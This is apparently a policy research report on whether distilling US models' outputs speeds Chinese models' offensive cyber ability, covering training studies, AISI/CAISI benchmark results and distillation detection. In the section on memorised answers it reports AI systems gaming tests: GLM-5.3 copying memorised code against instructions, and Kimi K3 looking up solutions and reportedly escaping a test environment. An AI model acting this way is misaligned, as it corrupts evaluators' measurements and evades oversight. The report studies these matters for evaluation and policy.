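None of the five studies measured how much a US teacher model adds to a student model's ability to attack. One reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic contractually restrict distillation of their models, so CTF-Dojo avoided using them. The results do show that training on security transcripts works, sometimes with only a few hundred examples, and that the teacher need not be American. A Chinese developer whose requests Claude refuses could have a Chinese model attempt the same tasks. US outputs might still contribute indirectly. CNAS points out that once one Chinese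 developer has absorbed a US model's abilities, others can distil them from that developer's model.

### Ordinary programming

The companies and agencies say the Chinese laboratories mainly wanted coding, tool use and reasoning skills, so the more pressing question is whether a student model can learn attack skills from transcripts of ordinary work. Debugging resembles searching for vulnerabilities because in both, the model guesses where a fault lies, runs the program to test the guess, and tries again if the guess is wrong.

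Luo and colleagues tested a version of this by training a second copy of Qwen3-32B on 4,000 transcripts of general command-line tasks and giving it the same vulnerabilities to repair. Its success rate rose from 5% to 22%, a gain more than half as large as the one from the security transcripts.

Much of what the students learned was general working habits, such as testing a repair before submitting it. The original Qwen3-32B took about 16 steps per task and submitted its repair untested. After training on the security transcripts, it took about 58 steps, exploring the code and checking its repairs. Lbath and colleagues found the same weakness in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, which tested its repair on only 21% of tasks before training and 83% after. Its success rate on the tasks where it tested its repair did not improve, so its entire gain came from reaching the testing stage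 more often. A student could also learn to test its work from transcripts unrelated to security, such as ones about a payroll system.

*Cyber-Zero* contains evidence against this kind of transfer. Zhuo and colleagues gave their capture-the-flag challenges to two models that other researchers had trained to fix software bugs. The smaller one solved none, and the larger one solved 13%, compared with 23% for a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size. Even after training on security transcripts, the bug-fixing models did slightly worse than general-purpose counterparts given the same training. Zhuo and colleagues concluded that debugging skill does not transfer to security, which requires more exploration and specialised tools.

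That conclusion is probably too broad. The smaller model failed because it could no longer follow instructions properly, which suggests that its training had been too narrow. A large laboratory would mix coding transcripts with many other kinds of data. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a model that gets better at programming automatically gets better at hacking, and Luo and colleagues' more favourable result concerns repair rather than attack. These studies don't measure how much general coding data improves a model's ability to attack real software.

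Even if US developers blocked every direct request for attack help, ordinary programming would still be the most important of the four ways. Developers could refuse to write exploits without losing many customers, but customers pay for debugging, so developers can't refuse that too. A request to explain why a program crashes on a malformed file looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner, an attacker or a laboratory collecting training data. A safety classifier that looks for dangerous content therefore has nothing to find, and the provider can only look for other signs of extraction, such as the volume of requests.

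Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) that fine-tuning a model on a safeguarded model's harmless-looking answers could bring out harmful capabilities. They tested this in chemistry, not cybersecurity.

### Exercises and grades

A teacher model can also help train a student model through reinforcement learning, which requires tasks and a way to score the student's attempts. Anthropic says the laboratories it accused wanted either good answers to train on directly or tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning.

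Security exercises take a long time to build by hand. Each needs a vulnerable program that runs, a description of the task and a test for success. Luo and colleagues write that experts report spending 5 to 24 hours on each vulnerability, while their system of cooperating Claude agents took 48 minutes on average. The agents also wrote tests that demonstrated each vulnerability before it was repaired. This was legitimate defensive work, but a developer could also give the same vulnerable program to a student model and reward it for breaking in.

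But a model's first draft of an exercise is often useless. Lbath and colleagues made 16,172 attempts to plant a vulnerability, and 1,034 passed their checks. Many of the rejected programs compiled and ran normally, but the researchers could not trigger the intended flaw. A developer who collected exercises from Claude without running them would end up with many broken ones.

The teacher is less useful for grading security work than its value elsewhere suggests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train a model to trigger known flaws in real software. Xiaomi's engineers found a language model too unreliable for scoring because its verdicts on the same attempt varied. They instead used a program that compares the type and location of the crash with those in the original bug report. The exercises came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that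 automatically searches open-source software for flaws and has produced tens of thousands of manually confirmed cases. A developer therefore doesn't need a US model to grade this kind of practice, and may not need one to write the exercises.

Crashes are unusually easy to check, though, because a program can detect whether an input triggered a particular memory error. It is harder to write a program that assesses whether an intruder halfway through a network has made a sensible choice. A capable teacher model might be more useful for judging such choices, if its judgements were consistent enough to train on.

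### Reasoning traces

A transcript shows that a model opened a certain file, but not always why. A reasoning trace gives the reason, such as a suspicion that the program uses a length field without checking it. A student model trained on many such explanations may be able to apply the same reasoning to a different program, where the original commands would be useless.

The clearest evidence that reasoning traces can help comes from mathematics. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. The number of questions it solved on a 30-question competition exam rose from 8 to 15. The test was small and did not involve hacking, but a US model's reasoning helped a Chinese one with very few examples.

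Because many US developers hide these traces, a laboratory may have to ask the model to reconstruct them, as the DeepSeek accounts allegedly did. Anthropic says that Moonshot also tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces in a later phase of its campaign. An explanation written afterwards may be a poor substitute for the original. Zhuo and colleagues ran into this problem when they had a model write a complete hacking transcript in one go. The results had little of the exploration and recovery from mistakes that real attempts contain, so a student model trained on them would not learn to recognise when an approach is failing.

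Hiding the reasoning also protects less when the model is using tools. If Claude is working on a customer's computer, the customer can record every command and its result, including the failed ones. Someone who sees a model read a function, write a small test and then abandon the idea can guess much of its hidden reasoning. Transcripts of ordinary programming therefore contain some of the information in the hidden reasoning.

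### The limits of imitation

Earlier research casts doubt on how much ability a model can gain this way. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged most of the resulting answers to be as good as ChatGPT's. More exacting tests showed that the trained models had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style but had closed little of the gap in ability, except on tasks that the training answers covered closely. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more by improving the underlying model than by collecting more answers to imitate.

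Reasoning distillation has since weakened that conclusion. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 73% on the same kind of mathematics competition. The same base model scored only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. For a model of that size, training on a strong model's reasoning worked better than large-scale reinforcement learning, and was probably far cheaper.

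The student models started from stronger base models than in 2023, and they imitated long worked solutions instead of short answers. In the security studies, researchers also discarded failed attempts, which kept the teacher's confident but wrong answers out of the training set.

*CyberForge* shows that Gudibande and colleagues' concern still applies to weak students, which can copy a teacher's manner without gaining much of its ability. The teacher, GPT-5.4-mini, writes a change and tests it in a single command in 51% of its turns. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma went from doing this in 7% of its turns to 55%, yet repaired only 17% of the vulnerabilities, compared with GPT's 74%. The 31-billion-parameter version did it in only 22% of its turns but learned to repair almost as many vulnerabilities as GPT.

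Lbath and colleagues also counted which tasks each student had learned to solve. Of the tasks that GPT could solve and the original student could not, the larger Gemma learned to solve 62% and the 12-billion-parameter version only 18%. The larger model also repaired ten vulnerabilities that neither it nor GPT could previously repair. Chinese laboratories train models many times larger than either of these, so the 2023 result is a poor guide to what they could gain. The number of transcripts also matters. In a separate test, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did worse after training on 220 transcripts than with no extra training, and improved only when the researchers trained it on more.

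Imitation can give a capable student model a sound method, familiarity with the tools and examples of how flaws are found. It also makes later reinforcement learning more productive. That training rewards success, so a model that almost never solves an exercise learns little. CNAS notes that after supervised fine-tuning, a model can solve more of the problems it meets in reinforcement learning and so learn from harder ones.

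A student model's own trial and error matters most where its teacher's outputs contain few useful examples. If Claude refuses to develop a working exploit, its transcripts contain no successful example to copy. A student also makes mistakes that its teacher never had to recover from. DeepSeek similarly said in 2025 that distillation was the economical way to improve smaller models, but that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), a study of models trained to write exploits, also proposes reinforcement learning as the next step after imitating reasoning traces, with rewards for partial progress such as reproducing the original failure.

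The developer needs somewhere for the model to practise attacks. Public bug collections are enough for learning to crash a single program, but learning to move through a company's network requires whole networks to attack. Claude could also help build these, although Luo and colleagues found that their Claude agents succeeded less often when an exercise needed three or more connected systems.

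## How the offensive capability of the Chinese models is measured

Testers can measure how well a model attacks computer systems without knowing how it acquired the skill. The most detailed public results come from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Irregular, an AI security research company, publishes its own tests, and Anthropic has tested a model from its competitor Z.AI. Most of the leading Chinese models have open weights, so testers can run them on their own servers without the developer's help.

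### Three kinds of test

The simplest tests consist of many short, separate problems, such as reverse-engineering a program or breaking a badly designed cipher. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* draws on a set of 96 such tasks. A data analyst who knows little about security could solve the easiest, while the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a platform at Arizona State University. With so many tasks, a few lucky successes hardly change a model's score. However, short tasks don't show whether a model can combine its skills in a long attack.

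Exploit-development tests examine one skill in more depth. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw, and then builds the most powerful exploit it can. Each flaw has 16 flags, which the model collects as it progresses:

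- reaching the faulty code and crashing the program
- reading and writing the program's memory at will
- taking control of what the program does next
- running code of the attacker's choice ("arbitrary code execution")

CAISI reports the percentage of all flags that a model collects, so a model can score 30% without completing an exploit. Browser exploits are among the hardest to write. A high score is strong evidence of skill at writing them, but weaker evidence of skill at other attacks, such as exploiting a badly configured company server.

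A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in from outside. Ranges come closest to a real intrusion, but few exist and each attempt uses up to 100 million tokens, so testers typically make only ten attempts per model.

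A program usually grades the model's work. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* explains that most benchmarks check the outcome, such as a crash or a piece of hidden text, because there are many ways to exploit a flaw. Testers can also check the transcripts to confirm that the model completed the task as intended.

### How far behind the open-weight models were in July 2026

In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of the capability lag, the time between the release of a leading model and that of a later model that performs as well. It used 70 of its short tasks, which allowed it to compare new models with older ones, and gave each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released in June, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which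 was five months older.

On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI's headline estimate, based on these results, is a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the cyber range than the headline suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the US frontier in hacking even when it was new. In long attacks, V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the US frontier.

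AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. They are also harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the skill to get past that obstacle or lost track of what it was doing in a long task, and the step count is the same either way.

A lag in months shows when US models were equally good, but not how much better they have become since. A four-month lag is a larger difference in capability after a sudden jump than when US models are improving slowly. AISI's comparison models all came out by February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in April that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned that its July results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those gains.

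The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if failure is partly due to chance, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

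GLM-5.2's price advantage was larger on the short tasks. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

### Kimi K3

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and before its weights were due. They ran only some of their tests because of K3's hosting arrangements. K3 was better than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, but far behind the leading US models.

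| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of flags | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives more exact ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for K3 and 76.2% for the US models. K3's score comes entirely from partial progress. It often got some way towards an exploit but never reached the point where an attacker could run their own code in the browser.

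K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. The two US models that completed it most often did so in six and seven of ten. The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. TechInformed adds that the single success doesn't show how reliably K3 could attack real corporate networks.

The testers did not name the US models behind the 76.2% average, which makes the gap hard to interpret. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores for three named US models, all too low to produce that average: 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. A change in the test probably explains little of the difference, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the earlier report and 24% in the later one. The unnamed models are most likely newer and stronger. K3 was only six to nine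 points behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which were already on general sale, but 44 points behind the unnamed group.

Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 did well on short tasks, including forging certificates and exploiting a browser. It was also the first open-weight model to solve any of the multi-stage attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which Irregular calls a meaningful improvement on GLM-5.2. No publicly evaluated model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed US models first did so in early 2026, roughly half a year before K3. K3 had no confirmed success on FrontierCyber, where a model searches real software for flaws.

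Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* credits GLM-5.2 with strong reverse engineering and custom exploit development on the short tasks, so its failures on these tests were not due to a lack of basic technique. It attributes most of the remaining gap between open-weight and leading US models to reliability over long operations, where a model has to keep track of what it has learned and recover from setbacks.

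### GLM-5.3 and the tests since August

Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, did much better at exploit development. When Z.AI announced it on 14 August, it warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Outside testers have since confirmed much of the claim about the model's abilities, which Z.AI had commercial reasons to make.

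Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and published the results on 29 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410 (14%). These rates are too close to show that either model is better. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so by this measure a Chinese open-weight model matched it about four months later.

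Anthropic sells a competing product and has argued for stricter controls on Chinese laboratories, so it had an interest in showing that GLM-5.3 is dangerous. But the result also means that a competitor had caught up with a model Anthropic considered exceptional. Anthropic's account of the tests, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), cites a separate CAISI assessment of 17 September, which also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

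A model that matches Mythos Preview does not necessarily match the best US models. The unnamed models in the July test achieved arbitrary code execution on nearly half of the 41 flaws, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 14% of Anthropic's attempts. Different test conditions may explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

GLM-5.3 also took full control of the target program's execution in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks from Anthropic's own exploitation benchmark, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. In a less formal test, Anthropic's researchers used the model to look for unknown flaws. It found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two known flaws into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of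 computing, at a cost of $20.40. The researchers were experts who knew which targets and ideas were worth pursuing, so these sessions don't show how much a less skilled attacker would achieve.

GLM-5.3 remained well behind US models on long attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it solved three of the 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another test in which one or more closed models solved all 12 scenarios. US models had gone from solving none of the scenarios to solving nearly all of them in less than a year.

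Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That fits Anthropic's results, since GLM-5.2 produced no complete browser exploits in the July test.

Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ. The US government puts it at around four months, according to The Straits Times. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, reports an estimate of six to seven months from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results into an index of cyber capability. Such estimates depend on which tests they include. For example, a model that is strong at browser exploits but weak at long attacks will have a shorter lag on ExploitBench than on a cyber range.

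| Model | Tester | Basis of the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | "The Last Ones" | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, as reported by The Straits Times | CAISI's cyber assessment | About 4 months |
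| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, as reported by Barry | Index of cyber capability | 6–7 months |

There appear to be no published cyber tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V4.1. This matters most for K3.1 Pro, because Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's offensive ability. Without an independent test, nobody outside Moonshot can tell how large the reduction was, or whether further training could reverse it.

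### What a 400-point lead means

CAISI combines each model's results into a single score on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. Its method treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A lead of R points therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(R/400).

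Ten times the odds is usually much less than ten times the probability. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, so its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task 91% of the time, less than twice as often. The probability rises nearly tenfold only for very hard tasks. If the weaker model succeeds 1% of the time, the stronger one succeeds about 9% of the time.

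A 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of solving a task, but reports of CAISI's results sometimes confuse odds with probability. Digital Today, for example, wrote that DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead of about 200 points over Kimi K2.5 made it three times more likely to solve a task. On a task that K2.5 solved half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 76% of the time, or about one and a half times as often.

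Those scores also measured general ability. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier, but that figure covers mathematics, science, programming and abstract reasoning as well as hacking. CAISI also calculates a separate series for cyber capability, in which, according to The Decoder, both the US and Chinese trend lines have risen since early 2025, with Chinese models gaining ground but still behind.

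Chinese models started with low scores on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The original DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, solved 17% of them, according to CAISI. Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, solved 40%, compared with 74% for GPT-5 and about 50% for gpt-oss, an open-weight US model.

Kimi K3's position in the cyber series is less certain than the other models' because CAISI estimated it from ExploitBench alone and used several benchmarks for the rest. The method also gives each model a single ability score for all cyber tasks, so it cannot represent a model that is good at browser exploits but poor at moving through a network. If K3 is unusually strong or weak at attacking V8, its score will be misleading for other kinds of attack.

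### How much could be luck

Ten attempts are too few to measure K3's success rate on "The Last Ones" precisely. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range from −9% to 29%, which is impossible at the lower end. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For an observed success rate p̂ in n attempts, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.1 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 2% to 40%. K3 might complete the range once in fifty attempts or twice in five.

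The same calculation for the US model that succeeded in six of ten attempts gives 31% to 83%, which overlaps with K3's interval. The completions alone are therefore weak evidence that the US model is more reliable. The average number of steps is better evidence because it includes the progress in every attempt, including the nine that K3 didn't finish.

The ExploitBench results are much less likely to be due to chance. Zero successes on 41 flaws gives an interval from 0% to about 9%, while 20 successes out of 41 gives 34% to 64%. However, this calculation treats the flaws as a random sample from a larger set. All 41 are in V8, so even a very precise result would leave K3's ability to attack other software uncertain.

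Irregular's result for GLM-5.3 counts scenarios that the model solved at least once, so it doesn't show how reliably the model solves them. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An attacker who can try repeatedly may care more about the chance of succeeding at least once, but in a real network each failed attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice him.

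### Errors that more attempts would not remove

Several other problems affect the results no matter how many times the testers repeat the tests. Some make the Chinese models look weaker than they are, and others make them look stronger.

#### Limited elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' results and thinks it therefore slightly underestimated them. Elicitation can have a large effect. Tencent (2026) built a system in which several agents, all running on Z.AI's GLM-5.1, divided up the work of triggering known flaws and checked one another's results. It solved 84.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues used, compared with Z.AI's published result of 68.7% for the same model running in Claude Code.

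When Tencent replaced GLM-5.1 with the newer GLM-5.2, the score rose only to 84.8%, according to Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026). The surrounding software had made far more difference than the newer model. Tencent reported these results itself and had to correct an earlier procedure that gave the agents feedback from the repaired program.

Better elicitation would raise Chinese models' scores, but it would probably raise US models' scores too, so the gap might not shrink much. Larger token budgets don't necessarily change the comparison either. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt and used all 96 short tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same US models. However, an attacker can go further than AISI did by fine-tuning an open-weight model on examples of successful attacks.

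#### Memorised and looked-up answers

A model can also solve a task because it remembers the answer. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find vulnerabilities in open-source code and found that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the model's behaviour as cheating. That test alone would not justify the word, because the instructions did not forbid using memory. In a separate test, Irregular did forbid it, and GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied memorised code anyway.

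This memory makes GLM-5.3 look better at analysing unfamiliar software than it is. It would still help someone attack the same open-source program, but it would not help with a company's private code. The V8 flaws in ExploitBench are also public, so a model's training data may include discussions of them. This is more likely for newer models, whichever country they come from.

Kimi K3 looked up reference solutions during a test by Frontier Security. Successes obtained this way are evidence that the model can find information, not that it can write an exploit, so testers who count them will overestimate K3's hacking skill. Ding and Anderson also report that K3 broke out of an AISI testing environment, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. It is unclear whether the two accounts concern the same episode. The joint UK and US assessment of K3 reports no looked-up answers,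 so there is no specific reason to lower the scores in it.

CAISI's results outside hacking are another reason to be cautious about public benchmarks. V4 Pro was about two months behind US models on the tests DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on CAISI's selection, which included private tests. GLM-5.2 did much worse than Opus 4.6 on a private programming test, although CAISI rated the two about equal at hacking. Both main benchmarks in the assessment of GLM-5.2's hacking ability are public, so CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag may be too short.

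#### No active defenders

"The Last Ones" has no security staff watching the network, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also built in a route to the target, which a real network may not have. These conditions make success easier than against a well-defended company, so the completion rates overestimate real-world success.

The effect of defenders on the gap between Chinese and US models is less clear. Defenders might stop a clumsy model early but miss a careful one, which would widen the gap if US models are better at avoiding detection. Step counts on an undefended range don't measure how well a model avoids detection. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* lists a separate set of tasks on evading security controls among its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, but Irregular's published findings on K3 don't give a score for evasion.

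#### US models with their safeguards switched off

For the capability tests, CAISI and AISI used versions of the closed US models without system-level safeguards such as safety classifiers. This is the right choice because a blocked request would otherwise count as a lack of skill. In CAISI's July tests, the US models still had their refusal training, so their scores may be slightly too low and the measured capability gap slightly too small.

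For an ordinary attacker, however, the difference between 32.2% and 76.2% overstates how much capability he loses by downloading Kimi K3 instead of using a US model available to him. The testers used a version of a US model that he cannot buy.

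## How much of that capability can be credited to US models

In June 2026 Anthropic told US lawmakers that the extraction of Claude's outputs would help Chinese companies reach "Mythos Preview-level" cyber capability sooner, according to Lawfare. "Sooner" compares what will happen with what would have happened if the companies had never seen those outputs. Capability transfer is a comparison of the same kind. Let O be the teacher's outputs, D everything else a laboratory trains its student on, and S the student's score on a test of attack skill. Then

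transfer = S(D + O) − S(D)

Testers can measure the first score on any model they can run. The second belongs to a model that nobody has built.

### The missing score

To find the second score for Kimi K3, Moonshot would have to retrain the model without US outputs from the point where they entered its training, if they did. This would be expensive, and publishing the result would mean admitting that it had used the outputs. Outsiders can't run the experiment because they don't have the training data. For example, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the data specific to GLM-5.3 among the details Z.AI has not disclosed. Moonshot has compared training with and without cyber data, but it removed that data regardless of origin, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the capability came from US outputs.

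The formula also leaves out what a laboratory would do if it lost access to a US model. Without Claude, Moonshot would probably use another model's answers or more of its own exercises. In an experiment by Lbath and colleagues, Gemma repaired 22 more of 150 vulnerabilities after training on GPT's transcripts than it had with no extra training, but only 12 more than after training on its own repairs. A government deciding whether to cut off a laboratory's access needs to know the gain over the likely alternative, which is even harder to obtain than the gain over no extra training.

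### Other sources of the same skill

By Z.AI's own figures, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploitation tasks, the number solved within two hours rose from 29 to 105. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that both models use the same base, so every gain came from post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on a huge body of text.

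Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article in a newsletter about AI training, argues that the model's improvement came mainly from Z.AI's skill at reinforcement learning rather than from distillation. It quotes the company as saying that it used more practice environments, more varied tasks and more computing power. The article points out that nobody can simply distil an environment or the systems that run thousands of them at once. That is mostly right, although Luo and colleagues showed that Claude can help to build the exercises. The base model was unchanged, so GLM-5.3 improved during post-training. A laboratory would normally use a teacher's outputs at that same stage, so the unchanged base model does not show whose data produced the improvement.

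Accounts of the training differ too. Axios reports that Z.AI specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks. KrASIA reports that Z.AI did not train it as a dedicated security model, and that the skill emerged as the company extended reinforcement learning to longer and more varied programming work. Both could be true if security exercises were a small part of a large set of training tasks. Either way, Z.AI's own training and the model's general improvement at coding could explain much of the gain.

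Other influences are just as hard to separate from a teacher's outputs:

- **Public security material.** Exploit write-ups and bug reports are available to every laboratory. Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 often relied on memorised code shows that such material can raise a test score directly.
- **Computing power.** Michael Kratsios, the White House official who accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, also alleged that it had access to Nvidia GB300 chips, which are subject to US export controls, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If he is right on both counts, better hardware explains some of what one might otherwise credit to Claude.
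- **Purchased exercises.** Interconnects reports that US data companies sell training environments to Chinese laboratories, possibly the same ones that US developers use. The size of this trade is uncertain. It would be an American contribution to Chinese models, but not distillation.
- **US model text on the web.** People post answers from Claude and GPT on forums and in code repositories. A laboratory that collects web pages will train on some of them without ever opening an account, and account bans won't prevent it.

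The word "distillation" in a Chinese laboratory's own documents doesn't necessarily mean that its model learned from a US model. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.AI's technical report on an earlier model in the series, describes "cross-stage distillation", which keeps a model from losing skills it gained in earlier stages of its training. The report doesn't mention a US teacher model in that step.

### One gain, three accounts

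Suppose a laboratory's old model scores 30% on a test of exploit writing and its new one scores 50%. To train the new model, the laboratory added a US model's outputs and its own reinforcement learning. Outsiders see only the two scores, not how much each addition contributed.

| Training added to the old model | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| US outputs only | 46% | 34% | 34% |
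| Reinforcement learning only | 34% | 46% | 34% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In account A, the new model would have scored 34% without the US outputs, so those outputs account for 16 of the 20 points gained. In account B, it would have scored 46% without them, so they account for 4 points. A US official could believe account A and a Chinese developer could believe account B, and no test of the finished model would show which was right.

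Credit is harder to divide in Account C, because neither the US outputs nor the reinforcement learning does much without the other. Removing either one lowers the gain by 16 points, so their contributions add up to 32 points out of a total gain of 20. This dependence could easily arise in practice, since imitation can bring a model to the level where it solves enough exercises to learn from them. Even if a laboratory ran all four versions, it could truthfully call its own training essential, while its accusers could say the same of the US outputs.

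### Tracing a student's teacher

Outsiders can't run the experiment, so researchers have looked for traces that a teacher model leaves in its student. Tests for these traces can show that a student learned from a particular model, but even a perfect test wouldn't measure how much the student improved as a result.

Whether a model calls itself Claude or GPT is the simplest evidence of whether it was trained on their outputs, but it is weak evidence. A model can pick up a false name from web text or a public dataset, and its developer can easily train it to give the right one. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models (27%) named the wrong developer. The 11 included models from the US institute AllenAI and the French company Mistral, so the error is not limited to Chinese models. One of Baidu's models named "OpenCore AI" as its developer.

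Comparing the wording of answers works better but has limits. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that neither the similarity between a student's and a teacher's outputs nor perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a piece of text, was enough to identify the teacher reliably. Patterns in the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech did better, identifying the teacher much more often than the 20% expected from random guessing, but the paper says they left "considerable room for improvement".

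Later methods differ mainly in what the investigator needs to have:

- *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) requires the student's weights, but not the teacher's weights or the training data. That suits Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose suspected teachers are closed.
- *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the student with the same model before distillation, which a developer may never have released. It also warns that most leading models may already have learned from one another, which makes it hard to find a clean example to test the method on.
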